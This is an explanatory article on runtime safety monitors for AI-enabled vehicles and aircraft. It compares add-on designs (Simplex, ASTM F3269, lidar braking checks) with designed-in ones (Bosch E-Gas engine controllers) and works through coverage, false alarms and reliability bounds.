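# Safety monitors for AI-enabled systems: adding them on or designing them in

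## What a safety monitor does, and what "added on" and "designed in" mean

A safety monitor is a component that watches another component during operation and raises an alarm, or triggers a safe action, when something looks dangerous. The idea is older than machine learning and has many names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists safety kernels, safety bags, checkers and guardian agents among them. The component being watched is called the monitored function, and in cars and aircraft it may now be a neural network that learned its task from examples. Nobody wrote a specification for the network that an inspector could check line by line, so safety depends more on the monitor.

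Engineers disagree about whether to add the monitor to a finished system as a separate part or design it together with the system from the start. The argument is harder to follow than necessary because "added on" and "designed in" each tend to describe both when the monitor is designed and how independent it is of the system.

### One cycle through a monitored van

A delivery van that drives itself through a city might use cameras to brake for obstacles. The cameras deliver an image several times a second, and a neural network, the perception stage, turns it into a list of objects, each with a position and a confidence score. A planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and a controller turns that choice into steering and brake commands.

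Engineers can add a monitor that uses the van's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor reads the van's speed and the distance to the nearest object in its path, and calculates whether the van can still stop in time. At 50 km/h, with firm braking (7 metres per second squared) and a delay of 0.3 seconds, stopping takes about 18 metres. If an obstacle comes within that distance plus a margin the designers chose, and the planner has not called for the brakes, the monitor raises an alarm. A switch then cuts off the planner's commands and gives control of the brakes to the recovery function, much simpler software that brings the van to a halt. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, and the Simplex architecture is its classic form.

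*Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) explains that data must flow from the system to the monitor without disturbing normal operation, while the monitor must be able to interrupt that operation through its connection to the controller. A van that has already been built may have neither of these connections.

The lidar is only one place to look for trouble. A monitor can check four things, and Ferreira and colleagues' survey gives a fair idea of what each is worth:

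- The AI's inputs. The monitor flags images unlike those the network trained on, because of darkness, say, or water on the lens. Such a check needs no knowledge of the network, and for the same reason it misses the network's particular weak spots.
- The AI's internal activity. The monitor compares the pattern of activity inside the network with patterns recorded during training. There is plenty of information here, but researchers have not agreed on which layers to read.
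- The AI's outputs. Low confidence is one warning sign, and a pedestrian who flickers in and out of existence between frames is another. Neural networks can also be wrong with high confidence, which limits what the scores are worth.
- The state of the whole vehicle, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. The van's lidar monitor belongs here.

That last kind is the easiest to understand and verify, but a laser return does not show whether an object is a pedestrian or a moving car. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a vehicle that stops for every sensed object is too cautious to be of much use. Recovery is also awkward. Systems that depend on vision usually either hand control to a human or brake hard, but the human may not react in time, and an emergency stop on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

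### Timing and independence

Added-on and designed-in monitors differ partly in when engineers conceive them. An added-on monitor comes after the system's design is fixed and changes that design little or not at all. For a designed-in monitor, engineers plan its data, computing time, sensors and authority together with the rest of the system.

The other question is how much the monitor shares with the function it checks. Anything they share can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables both. If the van's monitor used the same cameras as that function, low sun would blind both. If they ran on the same computer, one crash would stop both. If they were trained on the same data, both would lack examples of the same rare objects. Designers who worked on both might also build the same mistaken assumption into each, such as that obstacles always touch the ground.

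The two questions are independent, and real designs exist in all four combinations. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car in which one neural network did all the driving while a separate lidar monitor could trigger emergency braking. The monitor treated the network as a black box, so a team could attach the same design to a finished driving network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find runways in landing images and then fitted a monitor that reads the values just before the network's output. The network did not need retraining, but the monitor depends on the same features it is supposed to check. In SelectiveNet, a design that Ferreira and colleagues describe, a single network learns both to classify an image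 and to decline to classify it, so any change to the monitoring part requires retraining the whole network.

People in this debate tend to overlook the remaining combination. Zoox (2026), an Amazon-owned company that builds robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to assess the main system's planned path, and intervenes if the path is unsafe.

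| | Shares little with the monitored function | Shares much with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceived late | Lidar braking monitor around a learned driver (Terrosi and colleagues) | Monitor reading the internal values of a trained runway detector (Dario and colleagues) |
| Conceived from the start | Collision checker with its own perception (Zoox) | One network that learns to classify and to decline (SelectiveNet) |

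Zoox does not say when it developed the checker, so its place in the table rests on the company's broader statement that it built safety into the architecture from the start. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) likewise credits the clean-sheet design with making room for several layers of safety. The checker is not fully independent, since one company designed both it and the system it checks. Still, a monitor can clearly be both independent and designed in, so a case for independence is not by itself a case for adding the monitor late. Schwenger takes much the same view, recommending that engineers treat the monitor as an integral component during development while also calling it an "external safety component" that should not interfere with normal operation.

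### Coverage, false alarms and the accident rate

Coverage and false alarm rate measure how well a monitor works. Coverage is the share of hazardous situations created by the monitored function that the monitor detects and averts. Terrosi and colleagues compute it as the number of crashes the monitor prevented divided by the number that would have happened without it. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions when no action was needed.

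To measure coverage, Terrosi and colleagues first let the learned driver run without a monitor until it crashed, and recorded its actions. They then replayed the trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor could have braked throughout, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that the hazard never arose, and they could not have measured coverage.

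Coverage leads directly to the accident rate:

accident rate = rate of hazards × (1 − coverage)

Suppose the van's AI creates a hazard, meaning a situation that ends in a crash unless something intervenes, 100 times per million kilometres. A monitor with 95% coverage lets through 5% of these hazards, which leaves 5 accidents. At 99% coverage there would be 1. To get down to 1 by improving only the AI, with coverage still at 95%, its developers would have to cut the hazards from 100 to 20.

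The formula leaves out accidents that the monitor causes. Suppose the van averages 30 km/h, the monitor makes ten checks a second, and one check in a million gives a false alarm. The van then makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 830 km, or twelve for each real hazard. If one in a thousand of these stops causes another vehicle to hit the van from behind, false alarms add 1.2 accidents per million kilometres to the 5 that the monitor fails to prevent.

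Rear-end crashes of this kind do happen. In San Francisco in April 2024, a motorcycle hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind after the vehicle's software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard, according to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The document attributes the braking to the driving software and does not mention a separate monitor, but a motorcyclist would face the same hard braking if a monitor raised a false alarm.

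The measured performance of monitors can be far below 95%. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Three monitors in series, checking the flight conditions, the image and the network's internal values, caught 48% of those errors. They also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. The monitors were simple ones, chosen partly for illustration, and the test was strict, counting a runway as found only if the predicted box closely matched the true one. Rejecting an image is also much less serious than aborting a landing. Even so, the researchers judge the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

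### Why testing before release is not enough

If engineers could show by testing that the AI almost never creates a hazard, they could do without the monitor. The difficulty is the amount of testing. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it:

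e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below λ per hour takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...* (2021) derives the same rule for failures per kilometre. A single failure during the test increases the hours or kilometres required.

Testing for rare failures takes an impractical amount of time. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety. Its benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, would require 275 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour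 would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Zoox had about 3 million miles when it began charging passengers in August 2026, and a company executive told Axios that it had relied on analysis and simulation "rather than just driving a lot of miles". *Certified Control* (2021) also points out that a change to the code invalidates the evidence gathered before it.

Terrosi and colleagues describe how a monitor appears to reduce the testing needed, but they call the saving illusory. It comes from estimating the two factors in the accident formula separately. Showing directly that the van has fewer than 5 accidents per million kilometres would take 600,000 accident-free kilometres. Showing that hazards arise less than once per 10,000 km takes 30,000 hazard-free kilometres, and showing 95% coverage takes about 60 staged hazards, all averted. (Two claims at 95% confidence give at least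 90% confidence jointly, so this comparison slightly overstates the saving.) Terrosi and colleagues object that coverage depends on which hazards the AI produces, and retraining can change the mix.

A deeper problem than the mileage is that a test can only sample the world as the testers know it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the scientific bodies that advise the US government, finds that learned components have significant error rates for two reasons. Their sensors give an incomplete view, as when one vehicle hides another, and their methods are statistical, which tends to favour common cases over rare ones. More data helps with the second problem but does not eliminate errors.

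The report also finds that many of these systems work in an "open world", where they will meet new things even within their operational domain, the conditions their designers intended them for. A system therefore has to detect novelty, and the National Academies explain why no detector does so perfectly. A network learns to represent only the differences that mattered in training. If every lorry in the van's training images had opaque sides, nothing in training would have led the network to represent transparency, and a lorry carrying sheet glass might register as empty road. Novelty detectors are also hard to test, because once engineers have collected examples of a novel object, they will usually want to train on them, and then the object is no longer novel. A detector's estimated error rate therefore assumes that known novelties resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

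Such surprises do occur in service. In July 2026 Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles because one had missed thick smoke in Las Vegas and driven into the scene of a fire that was still burning, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026).

These findings support having some protection during operation, but they do not show which kind is needed. They also weaken the case for learned monitors, since a monitor built from a neural network has the same blind spots in principle. The National Academies ask for both a novelty detector for every learned component and better components.

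### The three positions

Supporters of add-on monitors argue that a simple, separately verified monitor with a trusted recovery function can bound the behaviour of almost any system, even one whose design is fixed and whose AI nobody fully understands. Supporters of designed-in monitoring respond that a monitor gets the data, computing time, sensors and authority it needs only if engineers plan for them while designing the rest of the system. Supporters of cooperative designs want the monitor and the AI to exchange information as they run. The monitor could then use the AI's estimates of its uncertainty, and the AI could change what it does in response to the monitor's warnings before an emergency stop becomes necessary.

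## The case for a separate monitor that can be added to any system

Engineers who favour add-on monitors focus on the part of the system they can prove correct. A team can prove that a few hundred lines of braking logic do what they should, so the engineers let that code override the neural network, which can then be as complicated as its job requires.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a program sorts a list with a fast new routine that nobody has verified. The program then checks that the result is in order and that no item is missing. If the check fails, it falls back on bubble sort, which is slow but short enough to prove correct. The final list is right whatever the new routine does. Sha notes that this would hold even if a human did the sorting.

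Sorting is an easy case, though, because checking a list is much easier than sorting it, and a failed attempt only wastes time. A van cannot undo a collision, so its monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent one.

The Simplex architecture applies Sha's principle to machines that move. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper and its use in aerospace to Sha's 2001 work. Simplex has a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple controller that is, and decision logic that chooses between them. Many times a second, the logic checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from its current state. The logic lets the high-performance controller's commands through while this is true, and switches to the simple controller just before it stops being true. Engineers call the states that pass this check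 "recoverable", and the safety argument amounts to showing that the machine never leaves them.

### The switching condition for the van

The delivery van's recovery function brakes the van to a halt, so a state is recoverable if the van can stop before reaching the nearest obstacle ahead. Let v be the van's speed, a its braking deceleration and d the distance to that obstacle. Once the brakes take effect, the van travels v²/(2a) before stopping.

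Two delays come before that. The monitor makes a check only every τ seconds, so the van may cross the critical distance just after one. The brakes then need another δ seconds to respond to the alarm. During the whole delay T = τ + δ, the planner might be doing the worst thing possible, which is accelerating as hard as the van can, at a rate c. The van would cover vT + ½cT² in that time and reach a speed of v + cT. The monitor can therefore leave the planner in charge until the next check only if

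d > vT + ½cT² + (v + cT)²/(2a) + margin

The earlier example assumed a speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), braking of 7 m/s² and a 0.3-second delay. With ten checks a second, T is 0.4 seconds. If the van can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it travels up to 5.7 metres in that time and another 15.4 while braking, or about 21 metres before any margin. The earlier figure of 18 metres left out the time between checks and the possibility that the planner is accelerating. On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 m/s², the distance grows to 33 metres. A monitor that cannot measure grip must always assume the wet-road figure, or it will underestimate the stopping distance when it rains.

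This condition accounts for the planner only through c, a physical limit of the van, so it makes no difference whether the planner is a neural network or whether anyone understands it. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA turned that observation into a theorem, using software that checks each step of a proof. Their rule requires designers to show that the system starts out safe, that it stays safe between checks under the unverified controller, that it is still in a state the backup can handle whenever the switching condition fails, and that the backup keeps it safe from there. Apart from limits on speed, the unverified controller can be a black box.

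Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to a drone following another drone, a drone sidestepping an oncoming one, and an aircraft confined to a cylinder of airspace. While trying to prove the first case safe, they found that the model had to include a limit on the time between checks.

The proof for the van holds only if the obstacle is not moving towards the van and the lidar reports it in time. If a child runs out from between parked cars ten metres ahead, the van is in an unrecoverable state before any monitor can act.

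### What the aviation standard asks for

The standards body ASTM has turned this pattern into a document for aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones: ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21. It calls the unverified part the complex function and surrounds it with verified parts, which work in this order:

1. An input manager receives data from the aircraft, some of it untrusted. It rejects or marks values that are corrupted or out of range, and checks whether independent measurements agree.
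2. The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output or both with a trigger threshold.
3. If the behaviour passes the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, and a switch makes that function the only source of commands.
4. Once the behaviour is acceptable again, the monitor may give control back to the complex function.

The trigger threshold lies inside a set of outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross. For the van, the threshold would be the 21 metres and the outer bound would be contact with the obstacle. ASTM describes four possible outcomes for a journey: the system does not reach the threshold, crosses it and comes back, crosses it and continues safely under the recovery function, or crosses the outer bounds as well. ASTM counts the last outcome as a failure of the whole arrangement.

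The ASTM standard also uses the word "coverage", but to mean the operating conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can deal with it, not the share of hazards averted. If a drone's monitor works up to a height of 120 metres and its parachute needs at least 30 metres to open, the covered range is 30 to 120 metres, and the designers need another recovery function for take-off and landing. The standard requires them to work out this range in advance and to use the system only within it.

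Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the verified parts must reach the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. The work of certification therefore moves from the complex function to parts small enough for people to certify.

With a separate monitor, designers can use components that would otherwise have no route to approval. ASTM mentions car parts with a long service history and products whose source code is unavailable. It also lists faster upgrades after certification as a benefit, although an update to the AI can reduce the share of hazards that an unchanged monitor catches. The design doesn't depend on what kind of function is being monitored. In the standard's worked example, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, the complex function is the human pilot. However, ASTM warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed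 complex function.

### A detector with known limits

The van's switching condition assumes that the lidar detects the obstacle. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) also tried to prove that obstacles would be detected, using a detector without machine learning. They had examined four fatal crashes of partly or fully automated cars for which investigators had published reports. In three, the software did not detect a vehicle or barrier in its path, and in the fourth it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and eventually ignored her.

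The detector is an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which relies on geometry. A spinning lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams at slightly different angles, and the lowest ones strike the road. Starting from the bottom, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line from each point where a beam lands to the next. The slope stays near zero on a flat road but jumps when a beam hits the back of a car. The algorithm marks a jump of more than 10 degrees as an obstacle.

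The beams spread out with distance, so a low object far away can slip beneath them. Bansal and colleagues used the beam angles and the height of the sensor to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to catch it. The exact curve is jagged, so they drew a straight line above it. The detector will always see an obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and how it is mounted. This leads to a speed limit. If the rules say that a vehicle must detect everything of height H or more, it can count on doing so out to a distance of (H − b)/k, or to the end of the lidar's range if that is nearer. Subtract a safety margin, and call what is left D. A vehicle with delay L and deceleration a can stop within D if vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D, which gives a maximum safe speed of

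v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For a simulated car that had to detect obstacles 0.75 metres high, the speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That implies a D of only about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100. D is so much shorter because the guarantee has to hold for the worst position of the beams, and a lidar with more beams would increase it. The calculation also assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, which is optimistic because the researchers measured delays of up to 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 for handling the fault. With the van's delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit would drop to about 56 km/h, which is still fast enough for a city.

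The monitor compares the obstacles it detects by lidar with the AI's list of objects, and brakes only if one is missing from the list and the car could hit it before stopping. This partly addresses Ferreira and colleagues' complaint about vehicles that stop for every sensed object. But the monitor needs access to the AI's list, and it does not prevent other mistakes, such as the AI detecting a deer and driving into it anyway.

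Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's robotaxis, using 16 clear-weather scenes with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Automatic scoring counted 163 misses. The researchers checked each one by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two, and concluded that the detector had missed none. But they were judging their own work, and thousands of labels from 16 scenes are far from independent samples. The simulation results are more convincing. When the researchers deleted obstacles from the AI's list, cars that started below the speed limit did as well as cars that braked fully from the start, but cars that started above the limit crashed more often.

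The guarantee's conditions matter at least as much as these results. It covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The mathematics covers the step that separates obstacles from road, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise. Most importantly, the laser light has to return to the sensor. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The safe speed falls with the range, so the system needs some way to detect these conditions.

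### Multiplying a failure by an imperfection

Even if a monitor is simple enough to verify, engineers cannot calculate how much safety it adds just by multiplying its failure rate by the main system's. Two complex programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will usually fail together more often than once in a million demands, because situations that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

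Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is simple and hard-wired. Call the complex one channel A and the simple one channel B. For A, assessors estimate the chance that it fails on a random demand, meaning an occasion when it ought to act. For B, they estimate the chance that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

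P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The proof starts from the fact that both channels can fail together only if A fails and B has a flaw. In the worst case, a flawed B fails every time A does, so the chance of a joint failure on a given demand is at most the chance that A fails on that demand and B has a flaw. A flaw in B is a permanent feature of its design and does not depend on the demand. Learning that B is flawed therefore does not change the chance that A fails on that demand, so the upper bound is the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B has a flaw.

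This works only if either channel can make the system safe, if "perfect" refers to the right safety requirement, and if the assessors know both probabilities. In practice they are unsure of them, and a misunderstood requirement could spoil both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

In one example, channel A fails once in 1,000 demands, channel B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000. The bound is the product of the two channels' figures plus C, which comes to about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If both channels improved to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, improving the channels hardly lowers the bound, because C stays the same.

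*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) returns to the uncertainty about the probability that A fails on a demand and the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. Assessors who are 95% sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

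The same reasoning works with rates for a monitor that watches a continuously running system. Suppose the van's AI creates 100 hazards per million kilometres, its monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and parts that the two share cause 0.5 accidents. The bound is 0.5 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.5 accidents per million kilometres, against 5 for a monitor with 95% coverage. The two figures mean different things, because the 1.5 is an average of two possible outcomes, weighted by the assessors' beliefs, and a regulator who approves the fleet will get only one of them. The assessors are 99% confident that the monitor has no flaw, in which case the vans have 0.5 accidents per million kilometres. If it does have a flaw, every van in the fleet has the same one, and the bound allows up to 100.5.

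It is also doubtful that much of a perception monitor could be "perfect" in this sense. Littlewood and Rushby apply the word to how a monitor carries out its rule. They treat whether the rule fits the actual situation as a matter of reliability, because that varies from one occasion to the next. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. Its designers had considered such readings implausible and taken them as a sign of a faulty data bus. Following its rule exactly, the monitor reset the bus, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while. In the van's case, the stopping-distance calculation could plausibly be perfect, even though the lidar's view through fog could not.

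### Leaving the finished system alone

An add-on monitor also has the practical advantage that it need not disturb a system that already works. *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010) discusses systems such as airliners' flight controls, which must be more reliable than testing can show. A monitor could add confidence in such a system, but a badly fitted one could invalidate the evidence that engineers already have.

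Goodloe and Pike therefore say that a monitor must not change what the system does when it is behaving correctly, make the system much harder to recertify, or upset its timing. The monitor must also fit within the limits on size, weight and power. The timing constraint is the easiest for software teams to break. If the van's monitor ran on the planner's computer and delayed the planner by a few milliseconds, the planner might begin to miss deadlines it had always met in testing. Putting the monitor on a separate computer avoids this problem but uses more space, wiring and electricity.

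The least intrusive kind of monitor only reads the messages that a system's parts already send each other. *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle* (Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2015) describes one such monitor, EgMon, used on a vehicle with commercial parts that the team could not open up to insert checks. EgMon read the messages on the vehicle's internal network, translated them into simple true-or-false statements, and tested these against safety rules with time limits, of the kind "if an obstacle is close, a brake command must follow within half a second". When the team ran it on logs from the vehicle's tests, EgMon found violations of several safety requirements.

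That is a good result for a tool that required no changes to the system, and the people who built and tested the vehicle could presumably have used it earlier. But replaying logs only shows that a monitor can find violations, and doesn't show that it could have prevented them. A monitor that only listens to network traffic also misses anything the components don't send. If the camera's software discards a faint detection of a pedestrian before reporting its objects, the traffic looks normal.

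Daian, Manja and colleagues (2016) built RV-ECU, a prototype safety monitor for ordinary cars. It watches the car's network, can act on some violations of its safety rules, and accepts new rules after the car has been sold. The researchers used past recalls to argue that a new rule could sometimes replace a more expensive software recall.

### A neural network taxies an aircraft

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, added a complete monitoring arrangement to an autonomous taxiing system from Boeing. A neural network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centre line of the runway or taxiway, and the steering followed that estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the monitors around the network. One estimated the same distance from GPS, another found the painted line with conventional image processing,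 and a third used inertial sensors when the other two were unavailable. A selector picked the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence. Collins used formal specifications to generate the selector and the component that chose the response, with proofs that both were correct.

The monitors could command the aircraft to slow down as well as halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

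To provoke failures, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and then taxied at four in the afternoon, when the light is different. Another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no count of runs, missed errors or needless stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it does. Like the network, the line-finding monitor needs a camera, although GPS provides a check that does not.

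### Machines that cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait as it could on a taxiway. Critics say this makes the idea of an add-on monitor much less general than its supporters suggest. Littlewood and Rushby partly agree. Their two-channel result suits machines with a safe state, such as a reactor that can shut down. If a machine has to keep running, an alarm only turns a malfunction into a loss of function, and something else must take over.

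Supporters reply that a recovery does not have to be a stop. Slagel and colleagues' drone moves aside and then continues. ASTM allows several recovery functions, with a rule for choosing among them. If none would work, the operation falls outside the covered range and may not take place. This approach is consistent but restrictive. For example, a van that cannot stop safely in the fast lane of a motorway and has no other fallback has to stay off motorways. A separate monitor can therefore be added only to systems whose owners will accept such limits.

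A more serious difficulty is that some tasks have no easy check. In Sha's example, checking that a list is sorted is simpler than sorting it. But judging whether someone at the kerb is about to step out is hard, and checking that judgement is about equally hard. Cofer lists this as a potential problem, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself. If they cannot, the monitor is a second complex function, and nobody could assign it a high probability of being perfect. The usual workaround is to monitor something cruder, such as distance, but cruder rules raise more alarms.

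### The price of caution

The van's switching condition, for example, treats every obstacle as stationary, so at 50 km/h it triggers the brakes whenever anything is within 21 metres, even a car moving ahead at the same speed. The van would have to stay at least a second and a half behind that car, and every driver who cut into the gap would set off an emergency stop.

The monitor could take the other car's speed into account. If that car can brake no harder than the van, the necessary gap shrinks to about 7 metres. But the monitor must then measure speed as well as distance, and its proof depends on an assumption about the other car's brakes. Most improvements of this kind remove some false alarms but add something else to verify. A monitor that drives as smoothly as the AI may be nearly as hard to check.

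ASTM tells designers to set the threshold so that the false alarm rate is acceptable, and to write that rate into the specification. Littlewood and Rushby show that this can be demanding when false alarms are dangerous. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a flaw that could make it miss failures already brings a large benefit, but the chance of a flaw that could cause false alarms may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless testing shows that even a flawed monitor would seldom raise one.

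Designers can also reduce a monitor's alarms by letting the main system overrule it, as seems to have happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. A separate unit watched the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect this was meant to prevent false alarms. One of the fuel computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, but it did not count as failed because it was still working out the right commands. Two engines ran out of fuel over Europe while there was plenty in the other tanks, and the crew landed at Amsterdam.

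## The case for designing monitoring in from the start

The A340's separate fuel monitor worked, but its alarm had no effect because the warning computer's designers had given priority to signals from other computers. Engineers who want monitoring designed in worry about decisions like that one. A monitor needs data, computing time and the authority to act, and it must get all three from the rest of the system. Once the design is fixed, these have been allocated to other functions, and a monitor added late can use only what is left.

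In the delivery van, a monitor added later might have very little to work with. The camera software may report only its final list of objects, the planner's computer may be almost fully loaded, and the brakes may accept commands from only one source. A team that plans the monitor at the start can reserve a data feed, processor time and a second connection to the brakes while these are still easy to provide.

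### What a late monitor has to work with

Schwenger argues that adding a monitor is considerably easier before the architecture is settled. Afterwards, engineers can make only minimal changes, because larger ones invalidate the tests they have already run. Added hardware changes an aircraft's weight distribution and power consumption, and added software can shift the timing of other components.

Even sending the monitor a message can cause the timing problem. Suppose the van's planner must issue a command every 50 milliseconds and needs 46 milliseconds to produce one in heavy traffic. If sending the monitor a copy of its data takes another 5 milliseconds, the planner misses its deadline by 1 millisecond in heavy traffic, when a late command is most dangerous.

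Schwenger accepts that a monitor which only listens to the internal network avoids these problems, provided that the network carries enough data.

An added-on monitor sometimes has plenty of data to work with. Engineers attached one to superARTIS, an autonomous research aircraft flown by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), close to the data logger. The logger already received all the relevant data and had enough spare capacity to forward it. The monitor could therefore check individual sensors, compare sensors with each other and verify that the aircraft stayed inside its permitted area.

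A monitor can fit well into an existing architecture that has a well-connected component with spare processing time. Designers who don't yet know what monitor they will want could prepare for one by sending all the system's data to the logger and leaving it some spare capacity. The monitor would then have the data it needs, though a logger normally can't send commands to the controls.

Reserving resources early also requires knowing how much to reserve. RTLola, the language in which Schwenger writes monitoring rules, rejects any rule whose memory use has no fixed limit. For example, it rejects "Every request must be granted within a second" because the monitor would have to remember every pending request, and nobody knows how many might arrive in a second.

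This makes the monitor somewhat less precise. To check that a barometer delivers 9 to 11 readings a second, an RTLola monitor counts them once a second. Suppose 3 readings arrive in the first half of one second and 7 in the second half, followed by 7 and then 3 in the next. Both counts are 10, so the monitor doesn't detect that the one-second stretch across the middle contains 14 readings. But designers know how much memory the monitor needs before they build it. On a programmable chip, a small monitor comparing two speed sensors needed 1,735 bits of memory and at most 1.7 watts. A hardware monitor of this kind shares nothing with the controller except the power supply.

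### Three levels in an engine controller

Car engines have had designed-in monitors for decades. In a car with an electronic throttle, a computer, rather than a cable, connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. It senses the pedal's position and sets how far a motor opens the flap that lets air into the engine, so a computer fault could make the car accelerate by itself.

One earlier solution was a second computer that watched the first. Bederna and Zeller, in *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*, a patent assigned to the supplier Bosch, wanted to save that computer, since fewer parts cost less and leave less to break. They put the engine control and its monitor on one microcomputer, as separate levels of software, and added a simple watchdog chip outside it. The arrangement works like this:

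1. The function level reads the pedal, the engine speed and requests from systems such as cruise control. It then sets the throttle, fuel and ignition.
2. The monitoring level compares what the driver asked for with what the engine is doing. In a later patent, *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, it calculates a permissible torque from the pedal and engine speed, and the actual torque from the engine load and ignition timing. A fault counter goes up when the actual torque is too high and down when it is not, so a momentary disagreement has no effect.
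3. The control level works with the watchdog chip to check that the monitoring level is still running. The chip sends a random question, and the question determines which monitoring programs have to run. Each program adds one to a first counter when it starts and two to a second counter when it finishes. The totals form the answer, which will be wrong if a program was skipped or got stuck.
4. After a wrong answer, the chip resets the microcomputer and, if necessary, cuts off the throttle motor or limits the engine's power.

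Correct answers show that the monitoring programs ran, but a program can run to the end and still calculate the wrong torque. The later patent therefore adds a test with false data. For example, while the driver's foot is off the pedal, the chip can make the microcomputer replace the real engine data every 200 milliseconds with values that imply far too much torque. A working monitoring level must then raise its fault counter to the limit and report a fault.

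If no report comes, cruise control may be the reason, because it raises the permissible torque and can hide the test. The chip continues the test while the microcomputer calculates the limit as if cruise control were off. If there is still no report, the chip shuts off fuel, ignition and air, or limits power.

An outside team would struggle to add all this to a finished controller, because the questions refer to particular programs, the false data need a way into the monitoring code, and the chip needs its own connection to the circuits that drive the engine.

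A working group of the German car industry association turned the three-level idea into a standard concept called E-Gas. Texas Instruments (2022) recommends it for other machines too, if the timing and available diagnostics suit them. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a blog post by the engineer nvdungx, lists the concept's guidelines, including keeping monitoring simple and testing the shut-off paths in every driving cycle.

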